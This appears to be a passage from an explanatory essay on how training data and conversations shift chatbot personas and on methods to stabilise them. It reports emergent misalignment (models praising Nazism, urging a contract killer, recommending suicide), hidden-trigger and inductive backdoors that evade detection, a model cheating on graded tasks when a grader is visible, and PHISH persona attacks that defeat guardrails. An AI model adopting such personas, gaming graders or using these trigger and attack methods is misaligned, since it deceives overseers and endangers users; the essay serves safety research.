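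Gupta and colleagues say their replication can't distinguish a changed persona from eroded safeguards or lost ability. On the evidence so far, more of the pattern is explained by the model inferring a persona from its training data, especially the milder effect of training on popular tastes and the difference between a vulgar persona and a cartoonishly villainous one. Eroded safeguards or lost ability probably contribute somewhat.

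Under either explanation, a developer can't ensure that a style is safe by checking the training answers one at a time. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows this in models fine-tuned only on non-vulgar answers that were appropriate in their own context, then tested in contexts where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

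## How narrow training data can give a model an extreme identity

The experiments on swearing and unpopular tastes borrowed their test questions from a study of insecure code. Jan Betley's team released that study in February 2025 and later published it in *Nature* as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers on many other subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In December 2025, Betley and some of his co-authors trained a model only on harmless facts, and it answered as Adolf Hitler.

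### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. They removed all comments and checked the variable names, so nothing in the data mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026), an Italian news report.

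The team then asked questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of the answers were harmful. These included claims that machines should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user with marital problems hire a contract killer. MeteoWeb reports a rate of up to 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Harmful answers were also more common when the team asked for replies formatted like code, as in the training data.

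A second data set contained only sequences of numbers from a model instructed to be evil. Training on these had a similar effect. Betley's team found no emergent misalignment when the numbers came from a model given benign instructions or none.

### What an unrequested flaw reveals

The most informative control used the same insecure code and changed only the user's messages, which now asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so neither the code nor its vocabulary can explain the effect.

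The two data sets differ in what the reply reveals about the speaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a user asks for flawed code, a helpful character and a malicious one would both write it 90% of the time. On the persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues, such an example carries no information about character. If the user instead wants working code, a helpful assistant might leave a flaw in it 5% of the time and a malicious one 90%. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so two multiply them by 324.

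One of *Nature*'s referees considered this reading unjustified, arguing that the model might have learned to treat the request for a class exercise as a strong cue and to write insecure code only when it sees it. The control can't exclude this, because the test questions didn't mention a class. Later work gives the inferred-intent reading some support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This fits the reading, because a speaker who hides an error looks more malicious than one who talks nonsense. But the obvious errors produced more absurd answers, which the scoring excluded as incoherent, and this may account for part of the difference.

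Another referee comment was that the model might only have lost its ability to refuse. Betley's team had tested this by fine-tuning other models to comply with harmful requests. Those models behaved very differently from the insecure-code models, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Training on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version.

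### Small and muddled effects

The 20% rate came from eight questions. The rate was considerably lower on 48 others that the team had fixed in advance, and a referee noted that it was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Because only a minority of answers were misaligned, the referee thought the results were too weak to show that the models had learned a misaligned persona. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most affected open-weight model, gave misaligned answers to the main questions only 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. Some of its misaligned answers may have been a by-product of this incoherence.

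Turner and colleagues answered this objection in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters.

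The incoherence objection doesn't hold for these models. The increase from 6% to 40% is harder to interpret, because the training data changed too. Several of the test questions ask for advice, so a model trained on bad advice doesn't have to generalise as far as one trained on bad code. Turner and colleagues checked whether the models were just repeating their training subject, and found that 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers weren't about sport. A model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin has still generalised a long way if it proposes a pyramid scheme.

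The effect has held up on larger question sets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions from outside the training subjects and collected eight answers to each. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice were misaligned in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases, respectively. The rate varies a great deal between questions, so a single percentage depends heavily on which ones a researcher asks. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations before any fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers.

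### Ninety facts about one man

In the insecure-code study, the model usually still answered as an ordinary assistant. A later experiment, described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), produced a much more complete change. Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 short questions and answers about a speaker's life, tastes and habits. Each answer was harmless and true of Hitler, but none was true only of him. One gave Wagner as the speaker's favourite music.

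After fine-tuning on 90 biographical facts that fit Hitler, GPT-4.1 adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. It had combined facts from separate training examples and then drawn on everything else it had learned about him. Ten independent facts that are each true of one person in five will together fit about one person in ten million. Real biographical facts aren't independent, but 90 of them leave few candidates, and Hitler is probably the one described most often in the pretraining text.

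Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) replicated this experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts and asked it each question about its identity 20 times, using a new conversation each time. A judge model classified 71% of the answers as matching Hitler after two passes through the data, and 99% after five. After five passes, the referee's objection about a minority of answers no longer applies, at least to the model's self-description.

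Betley and colleagues then hid the persona behind a trigger. They gave the Hitler facts a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples of a well-behaved assistant, which made up 97% of the data. The model behaved like Hitler when a question had that format and like an assistant otherwise. A tester who didn't know the format would have found nothing wrong, and neither would someone who read the training examples one at a time. In the replication, the model adopted the persona in 60% of its answers when the trigger was present.

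### The same facts without training

Berczi and colleagues also put the facts into the context of models they hadn't fine-tuned. With a few facts, Llama 3.3 70B still answered as itself. The Hitler persona took over at around six facts, and the rise followed an S-shaped curve. Such a curve is what one would expect if every fact adds a similar amount of evidence. In the simplest version, with k facts,

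log [P(Hitler) / P(assistant)] = −a + b · k,

where a is how strongly the model favours the assistant at first and b is the weight of one fact. If b is 1 and a is 6, the probability of the persona is 5% after three facts, 50% after six and 95% after nine.

Giving a model the facts in context produces a shallower persona than training it on them. Llama sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be compiling someone's profile, and Berczi and colleagues accept that models given the facts this way are largely role-playing. They have early evidence that fine-tuning makes a model take on the persona more fully. Role-play still affected other answers. Over 38 questions on ethics, science and daily life, Llama's average alignment score fell from about 91 to about 74 out of 100.

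The researchers also tried to remove the persona from the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by adding answers to its context in which the speaker is an AI without a body or a birthplace. When the model had been trained for two passes, this recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost, but after five passes it recovered only 14%. With the triggered model, answers in the trigger's format reduced the rate of the persona from 60% to 0%, but answers in ordinary format raised it to 72%. Apparently the model treated the ordinary-format answers as further evidence that it should be an assistant only when the trigger is absent.

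### Old names for birds

Narrow training data can change a model broadly even when it contains no facts about a person. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant answers with a name that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it also asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home.

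To explain why training on outdated bird names gave a model a 19th-century identity, Betley and colleagues compare three hypotheses about the assistant: it is modern, it belongs to the 19th century, or it is modern except when asked about birds. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only outdated names, so the data are strong evidence against the first hypothesis. The other two predict the data equally well, so the outcome depends on which was more probable under the model before this training. The pre-training data favoured the 19th-century hypothesis, since they contained many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who spoke that way only about birds. Similarly, Turner and colleagues had found that narrow misbehaviour required larger changes to the weights than broad misbehaviour to fit a data set of bad medical advice equally well. Betley and colleagues offer their explanation after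 the fact and have no method for predicting how a given data set will affect a model.

The Hitler facts bring out one particular man, whereas the bird names bring out a historical period, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that the model became a single 19th-century character. The two datasets also differ in their effects without fine-tuning. When Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 bird names in the context, they saw essentially no change. They suggest that a context can only bring out a character the model already knows well, such as a famous person.

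### Triggers that are missing from the data

In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues also created what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both. They trained GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where he is a protector. In the first film, set in 1984, the Terminator is a killer. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals, although neither the year nor such goals had appeared in that training data.

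A second test used strings of digits, each containing the hidden number of a US president. The model learned to act as the president whose number was in the string, and in some training runs it could also do this for presidents who weren't in the training data. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, it could not. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. There was no corresponding change in the training loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the jump.

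Inductive backdoors may also be hard to find inside the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that ordinary backdoors share. In a model with an inductive backdoor, these features were not strongly active, and changing them didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The only two features that consistently controlled it concerned Hebrew text and Israel, so a search for general signs of tampering would have missed them.

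### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

So far, the case for personas rests on how the models answer. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for them in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network with which Danilov and colleagues decomposed Gemma's role-play, and trained it on the model's pre-training data. It gave them 2.1 million features. For each one, they measured the average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice:

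change in feature j = average activation after − average activation before

The researchers took the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each in turn. Ten stood out because steering toward them made the original model misaligned and steering away from them made misaligned models less so. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

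The most powerful of the ten features is the one Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the examples of a Nazi war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist. In chats, the feature is most active when a user tries to get around the model's rules by giving it an abnormal persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Steering the insecure-code model away from it removed almost all of the misalignment, but this worked less well for a model trained on bad legal advice.

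Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. This may help explain why training on style alone can affect a model's values, although these features respond to people recommending the opposite of what is sensible, not to dry humor in general. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a satire feature increased factual errors. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several characters, in proportions that depend on the training data.

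Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them. Its written reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona", where the original model's reasoning had mentioned its role as ChatGPT. A reward carries much less information than a set of written answers, so the researchers suspect that the persona was already in the model and easy to bring out.

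Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

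*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona's directions before any misaligned model exists and checks the effect against random directions. This addresses the objection that a feature found by comparing a model before and after training might only describe the result of that training. If the paper's finding holds up, fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already had. The change can also be easy to undo. According to OpenAI, 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0%.

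### A name without malice, and malice without a name

The Hitler experiment changed both what the model calls itself and what it will do, but these don't always change together. The insecure-code models were malicious without claiming to be anyone in particular. Betley's team avoids saying that these models have goals, because their harmful answers don't seem to serve any purpose. The bird-name model responded as if it were in a different historical period, without becoming generally malicious. When Grok 4 gave its surname as Hitler, it was repeating web search results.

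*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tests whether a model that gives harmful answers after fine-tuning also describes itself as misaligned. It covers Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on six different data sets. Each model was asked to assess itself, say which of two AIs it was, recognise its own answers, and predict its own scores. Some models were consistent, in that they gave harmful answers, endorsed them, and identified themselves as the misaligned AI. Others, which the paper calls "inverted", gave harmful answers at high rates but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful answers when shown them.

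A developer who only asks a chatbot who it is would therefore catch the Hitler model, if the question had the right format, but miss an inverted one. Testing only for harmful advice would miss a model that has taken on a strange but harmless identity. The training data determines which of these failures occurs, so neither test can replace the other.

### Has this happened to a deployed chatbot?

One of *Nature*'s referees wondered whether narrow training data had given Grok an extreme identity, since its "MechaHitler" posts looked strikingly similar to the misalignment in the study. The known facts mainly suggest that the posts were caused by instructions xAI had revived. Grok behaved normally in private chats, but this is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems, because a persona learned in training can also depend on the format of the input. It is not known whether narrow data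 has given any chatbot in public use an extreme identity.

Betley's team consider emergent misalignment unlikely when developers choose their fine-tuning data carefully. Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of good and bad data partly support this. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or once 75% of the code examples were bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the test questions still showed no misalignment. Checking for bad examples would also fail to catch data like the Hitler facts, which contain none.

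The closest cases come from inside AI companies. Wang and colleagues found that the version of GPT-4o without refusal training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users unprompted. They think its helpfulness training probably caused this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. After standard safety training, their model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it carried out tasks on its own.

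In August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the regular model does. Its ethics changed only when a prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The model did not claim to be someone else in any of these cases.

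## Methods for keeping the persona stable

Instructions, conversations and training data can each shift a chatbot's persona, and developers have tried to prevent each kind of shift. The simplest methods change only the text the model reads. Others change its weights or correct its activations as it generates text. These have mostly done better in tests, but they require access to the model's internals and could stabilize a bad persona as well as a good one.

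### Repairing and publishing the system prompt

An operator can delete a bad instruction within minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. xAI fixed Grok this way in July 2025, and the chatbot then refused when users asked it to be MechaHitler. The fix needed no training and cost very little.

But this change to the prompt only fixed a fault that the public had already seen. Within a week, Grok 4 took the surname Hitler from web search results, and xAI had to add more lines to the prompt. No prompt can anticipate every text that might suggest a different character to the model.

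Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for risky lines, as reporters did with the one about "politically incorrect" claims. It doesn't reveal instructions added elsewhere, such as the lines xAI blamed, which came from unpublished code. To reveal those, an operator would have to publish everything the software adds to the model's context. Even then, readers would have had to guess the effect of the lines xAI blamed, which mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler. An operator learns more by testing a new prompt on hostile threads before release, first in full and then with one line removed at a time.

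### Guardrails around the conversation

A guardrail is a check or text that an operator adds around a model without changing the model. Sandhan and colleagues tested three guardrails against PHISH, an attack they designed that fills the conversation with personality questions and answers suited to the opposite character.

The first guardrail, in-context defence, uses the attacker's own method. The operator adds questions with answers that fit the intended persona. This slowed the attack but didn't stop it. If every answer counts as an equal piece of evidence about the speaker, with weight b, then n hostile answers and m defensive ones give

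log [P(attacker's persona) / P(operator's persona)] = −a + b · (n − m),

where a is how strongly the model favours the operator's persona at first. The operator then has to match the attacker answer for answer, and has to do so in every customer's conversation, because nobody knows in advance which one an attacker will pick. Sandhan and colleagues consider this impractical.

A plain warning against attempts to change the persona worked best of the three, but it stopped working once the number of planted answers passed a threshold. An operator who had tested it only against short attacks would have judged it reliable.

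In the third guardrail, the operator paraphrases the user's message before the model reads it, to break up the attacker's phrasing. Some paraphrases strengthened the operator's persona, while others kept the attacker's meaning and the persona failed completely. PHISH depends on what the answers imply about the speaker, so a faithful paraphrase should leave much of the attack intact. Paraphrasing also causes problems for honest users, since a language tutor can't correct a pupil's grammar if the software has already fixed it.

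These tests were a small part of a paper about the attack, and they didn't include a filter designed to detect it. Real customers rarely send long lists of completed personality questions, so these lists should be easy to spot. An attacker could rewrite the list as ordinary description, but descriptive text shifted the personas of all eight models much less than answered questions did.

### A reminder in the middle of the conversation

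Ding and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on models whose manner had changed after long programming sessions. Between the session and the next question, they inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens, consisting of two user messages, each with a scripted reply. In the first message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for a single command without introduction or formatting, and the scripted reply gives one in that form. Anyone who can send messages to the model can use this method, even without access to the system prompt.

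The researchers also tried putting the reminder in the system prompt. The scores below are averages over 12 points in one long session, on the scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like):

| Model | After filler text | After the session | With a reminder in the system prompt | With the reminder exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
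| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.77 |

The exchange worked slightly better than the system prompt on all four models. Ding and colleagues suggest that a recent exchange affects a model more than instructions far back in its context, which would also explain why the model's manner had changed during the session.

The reminder exchange makes a model more guarded than it would normally be, although the paper describes the result as restoring the original persona. Every model scored higher with the reminder than after filler text, and Opus 4.1's score tripled even though it hadn't drifted. Part of the gain follows directly from the wording, since the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the test question is what kind of code it finds most beautiful.

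To test whether the reminder's content mattered, the researchers built placebos with the same four-part structure but no mention of the model's identity. One contained a request for unit conversions, another for short headings and a third for numbered lists. On Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted, between 1.90 and 2.16 with a placebo, and 2.91 with the reminder. So roughly a quarter to nearly half of the improvement came from inserting any brief, orderly exchange, and the rest came from the reminder's content. Stating the same instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, scored 2.99 and so worked as well as the reminder exchange.

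The content of the inserted exchange made almost no difference to compliance with output formats. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for four strict formats that the reminder doesn't demonstrate, such as a table with an exact header. It complied in 82.1% of cases with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions. Because of these results, Ding and colleagues call the exchange a generic reset of the model's manner rather than a cure for drift.

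The two halves of the exchange, the identity reminder and the demonstration, also have different effects. With the identity reminder alone, models gave guarded answers about themselves, but only about 30% of their replies to the request for a single command had the right form, and these replies were more than 20 times as long as those after filler. With the demonstration alone, about 95% had the right form, but the models' answers about themselves did not change.

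The effect on self-description lasts for some time. On Sonnet 4.5, all five answers still received the top score after 20 further exchanges, and on Sonnet 5 the advantage over the placebo hadn't shrunk about 100 messages later. The improvement in formats had mostly faded by then. Nobody was attacking the models in these sessions, so the results don't show whether a reminder would keep working if a user argued with it.

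### Training a character into the model

The methods described so far add text to the model's context, where other text can outweigh it. Character training instead changes the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both shape their assistants' characters in post-training, but neither has published its full procedure. Maiya and colleagues published an open version and applied it to eleven characters on three small models.

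In the first stage, a person writes about ten first-person statements describing the character. For the humorous character, one statement is that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

The second stage is preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the written character and answers a set of prompts in that voice. The small model answers the same prompts in its usual voice. This gives a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ for each prompt x. With π for the model in training and π₀ for its original version, the method (direct preference optimisation) minimises

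loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1. Before training the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply about 22,000 times more likely and the rejected one 22,000 times less likely, the bracket rises to 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. Spread over a reply of 200 tokens, a factor of 22,000 is a change of only about 5% per token. Maiya and colleagues add two further terms that keep the model close to its original version and make the preferred replies more likely in absolute terms.

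In the third stage, the model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model with a relaxed persona, for example, explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts. They think this teaches the model details that the written description of the character leaves out, but they haven't tested this by varying the amount or source of the texts.

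When users ordered the models to drop any role-play, fully trained characters held best on average. Activation steering held much better than a system prompt on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The third stage of training also helped the characters recover when the conversation began with a reply in the ordinary assistant's voice.

Trained characters also wrote more coherently. GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the figures show how often it preferred the fully trained model:

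| Fully trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Preference training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

For Gemma, the advantage over a system prompt is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. GLM may also favour text that resembles its own, but that can't explain the advantage over models with only preference training, because those models were trained on the same replies.

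The method requires a separate training run for each character and can slightly reduce general ability. Maiya and colleagues tested three characters on five benchmarks and reported notable losses only for the malevolent one. But their figures also show Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness falling from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the one devoted to human flourishing.

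### How firmly a malevolent character holds

The malevolent character, the saboteur among the eleven, went through the same three stages. Maiya and colleagues report the robustness scores only as averages over all the characters, so it has no separate result. For Llama and Gemma, the average after an ordinary first reply was 0.95, so the malevolent character must have scored at least about 0.4, even if the other ten scored a perfect 1. It can't have disappeared completely in those two models, and it may have held as well as the others. Qwen's average of 0.86 is too low to rule out a score of zero.

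The benchmark results are more direct evidence that the character was present even when no prompt asked for it. Llama's score fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on general knowledge and from 59.2% to 41.9% on school science questions. The written character tells the model to give plausible but misleading information, so the model may well have answered wrongly because it was following that instruction. Qwen's general knowledge score hardly changed, but its truthfulness score fell by 19 points.

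The procedure is the same for good and bad characters. If a developer made a mistake in the written character, it would be as hard to remove with a prompt as an intended trait, and someone with bad intentions could use the method on any open-weight model. Maiya and colleagues therefore restrict access to the malevolent models.

### Rewarding good reasoning under attack

Another way to change the weights is to expose a model to hostile personas during training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) does this with Gemma 2 27B in a game where players can cooperate or defect. In a quarter of the training rounds, the model first receives one of several personas meant to undermine its ethics. Two more personas, the schemers Varys and Cersei from *Game of Thrones*, appear only in the final test.

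Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so a reward for moral actions had almost nothing to correct. A reward for moral reasoning gave feedback much more often. On 205 test scenarios, training with this reward and the hostile personas reduced the average damage from persona attacks by a factor of 5.8.

A version trained with the same personas and random rewards did not become measurably more robust, so exposure to the personas can't explain the gain by itself. However, the scenarios measure ethical conduct, and a model could keep its ethics while taking on Cersei's name and manner.

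### Limiting how far activations can move

Activation capping leaves the weights alone and corrects the model while it writes. Lu and colleagues designed it around the Assistant Axis. At chosen layers, software measures how far the activation h lies along the axis v and applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is a fixed threshold. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The "cap" is therefore a lower limit on how assistant-like the activation can be, and the part of h perpendicular to the axis does not change. This works only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, adding 2v would raise the projection from 3 to 11.

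Anthropic says it chose capping over constant steering because capping acts only when the projection falls below the threshold. Constant steering pushes every token toward the assistant persona, which risks damaging the model's abilities.

To set τ, the researchers looked at the projections of 912,000 answers in which the models had spoken as themselves or played other characters. They tried four percentiles of these projections as the threshold, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It lies close to the average for the default assistant's own answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold, so the method would often change ordinary replies, though usually only slightly.

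Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 persona attacks by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the same work. Without capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of the attacks succeeded, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%, far higher than the rate for the same questions without a persona.

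The researchers tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. None got noticeably worse, and some settings slightly improved the scores. But the researchers chose the best settings from many candidates using the same attacks and tests, so results on new material could be somewhat worse. The tests also leave out fiction and role-play, where a method that holds a model near its assistant persona is most likely to reduce performance.

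Lu and colleagues then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one, an increasingly isolated user told Qwen that he would never talk to anyone else. Qwen had originally promised to be with him forever, but with capping it still offered comfort and encouraged him to seek contact with other people. Llama had originally approved of a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the message as a sign of serious distress. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of an insider-trading broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Each replay reused the user's original messages, so these cases don't show how a person would have responded to the better answers.

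Other work suggests that capping has limits. Ding's group found that pushing Qwen back along the axis didn't restore its manner, and Yoo's group found that a threshold set on English text doesn't suit other languages. Capping also requires access to a model's activations. A company could apply it to its own models, but outside researchers need open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can leave the cap out. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in a commercial product as an open problem.

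### Training with the unwanted trait switched on

Capping keeps a finished model's persona stable, but it doesn't stop fine-tuning from changing what the model has learned. In their work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering to address this. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector of an unwanted trait, such as "evil", to the model's activations, and stops adding it when training ends.

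Counterintuitively, a developer can help keep fine-tuning from making a model more evil by pushing the model toward evil during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a projection of 1 on the "evil" direction and would need a projection of 6 to write the bad advice in a data set. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 5. If the developer adds the 5 from outside, the model already fits the data in this respect, so training changes the weights little along that direction. When the developer stops adding the 5, the model's projection returns to near 1.

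Chen and colleagues tested this on two small models and found that it limited the growth of evil, sycophancy and hallucination with little loss of general knowledge. Steering the finished model away from a trait also reduced the trait, but it reduced the model's abilities more. But the developer has to know which trait to guard against. A vector for "evil" would probably not have stopped the model trained on old bird names from answering as if it lived in the 19th century.

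A related method, latent adversarial training, also pushes activations in a bad direction but pairs the push with good answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from personality questionnaires. For each statement x, the software finds the small disturbance δ of the activations f(x) that does most to make the model agree with an undesirable statement. It then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

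minimise over weights [ maximum over small δ of loss( f(x) + δ, right answer ) ].

Preventative steering shifts the model's activations during training to fit the bad data, so that training doesn't have to change the weights to fit it. Latent adversarial training also shifts the activations, but it trains the weights to withstand the shift.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on personality traits in this way, with no examples of harm, made models about as resistant to attacks as existing methods did with 1,000 times as much data. On kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training, the improvement was 2.6 times as large as with those methods. This is surprising given Han and colleagues' finding that a prompt can change a model's self-reported traits without changing its behaviour. The results may differ because this method changes the model's weights and a prompt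 doesn't. The paper measures harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's manner or self-description also became more stable.

### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published the targets they train their chatbots toward. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, allows Claude to take on another voice or persona when an operator or user has a legitimate reason to ask. It compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every role. It also says Claude should resist attempts to unsettle its values or sense of self, including through role-play, sustained pressure or claims about a different "true self". An operator may give Claude a new name and personality but can't use them to make it abandon its principles.

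The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat an order hidden in a web page as information. Developers and users can change the assistant's tone within these limits, but the model shouldn't change its position just to please someone.

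Ranking instructions helps against planted instructions, but it doesn't address PHISH, which plants answers and gives no instructions. Those answers can affect a model even if it obeys every instruction in the right order of priority. Anthropic's text covers such pressure in principle. Both documents describe what the developer is aiming for, so neither is evidence of how a model behaves.

### Fixed and flexible personas

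A persona that nothing could change would be much less useful, although it would be easier to test and safer for distressed users. Novelists want chatbots that can play villains, history teachers want a Darwin who expresses Darwin's own opinions, and a company that trains its staff to spot insider trading may need a convincing broker. Operators pay for chatbots partly because they can customize how the chatbots speak.

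*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. It shows that this training makes models depend less on which persona a prompt assigns. This helps because a badly chosen persona can lower accuracy, and nobody can reliably predict the best one. But the training also weakens the models' ability to play a persona when the user wants one. The paper proposes a modified training method meant to keep the benefit without weakening this ability.

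The conflict is smaller if an operator fixes only some features of the persona, such as its refusals and its honesty about being a machine, and lets the tone vary. Some methods allow this better than others. The reminder exchange also suppresses harmless opinions, so it suits software that needs a plain answer better than users who enjoy a talkative persona. Character training can instill both a tone and its limits, but changing the tone later takes another training run.

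Activation capping is harder to judge. Capped Qwen played the broker but refused the crimes, which is what an operator would want. But the cap limits only how far the model moves from the assistant persona, so a cap strict enough to suppress a harmful persona, such as a demon, might also suppress a harmless one, such as a poet. Testing a capped model on fiction and role-play tasks as well as harmful requests would show how much harmless role-play an operator has to give up to prevent harmful responses.
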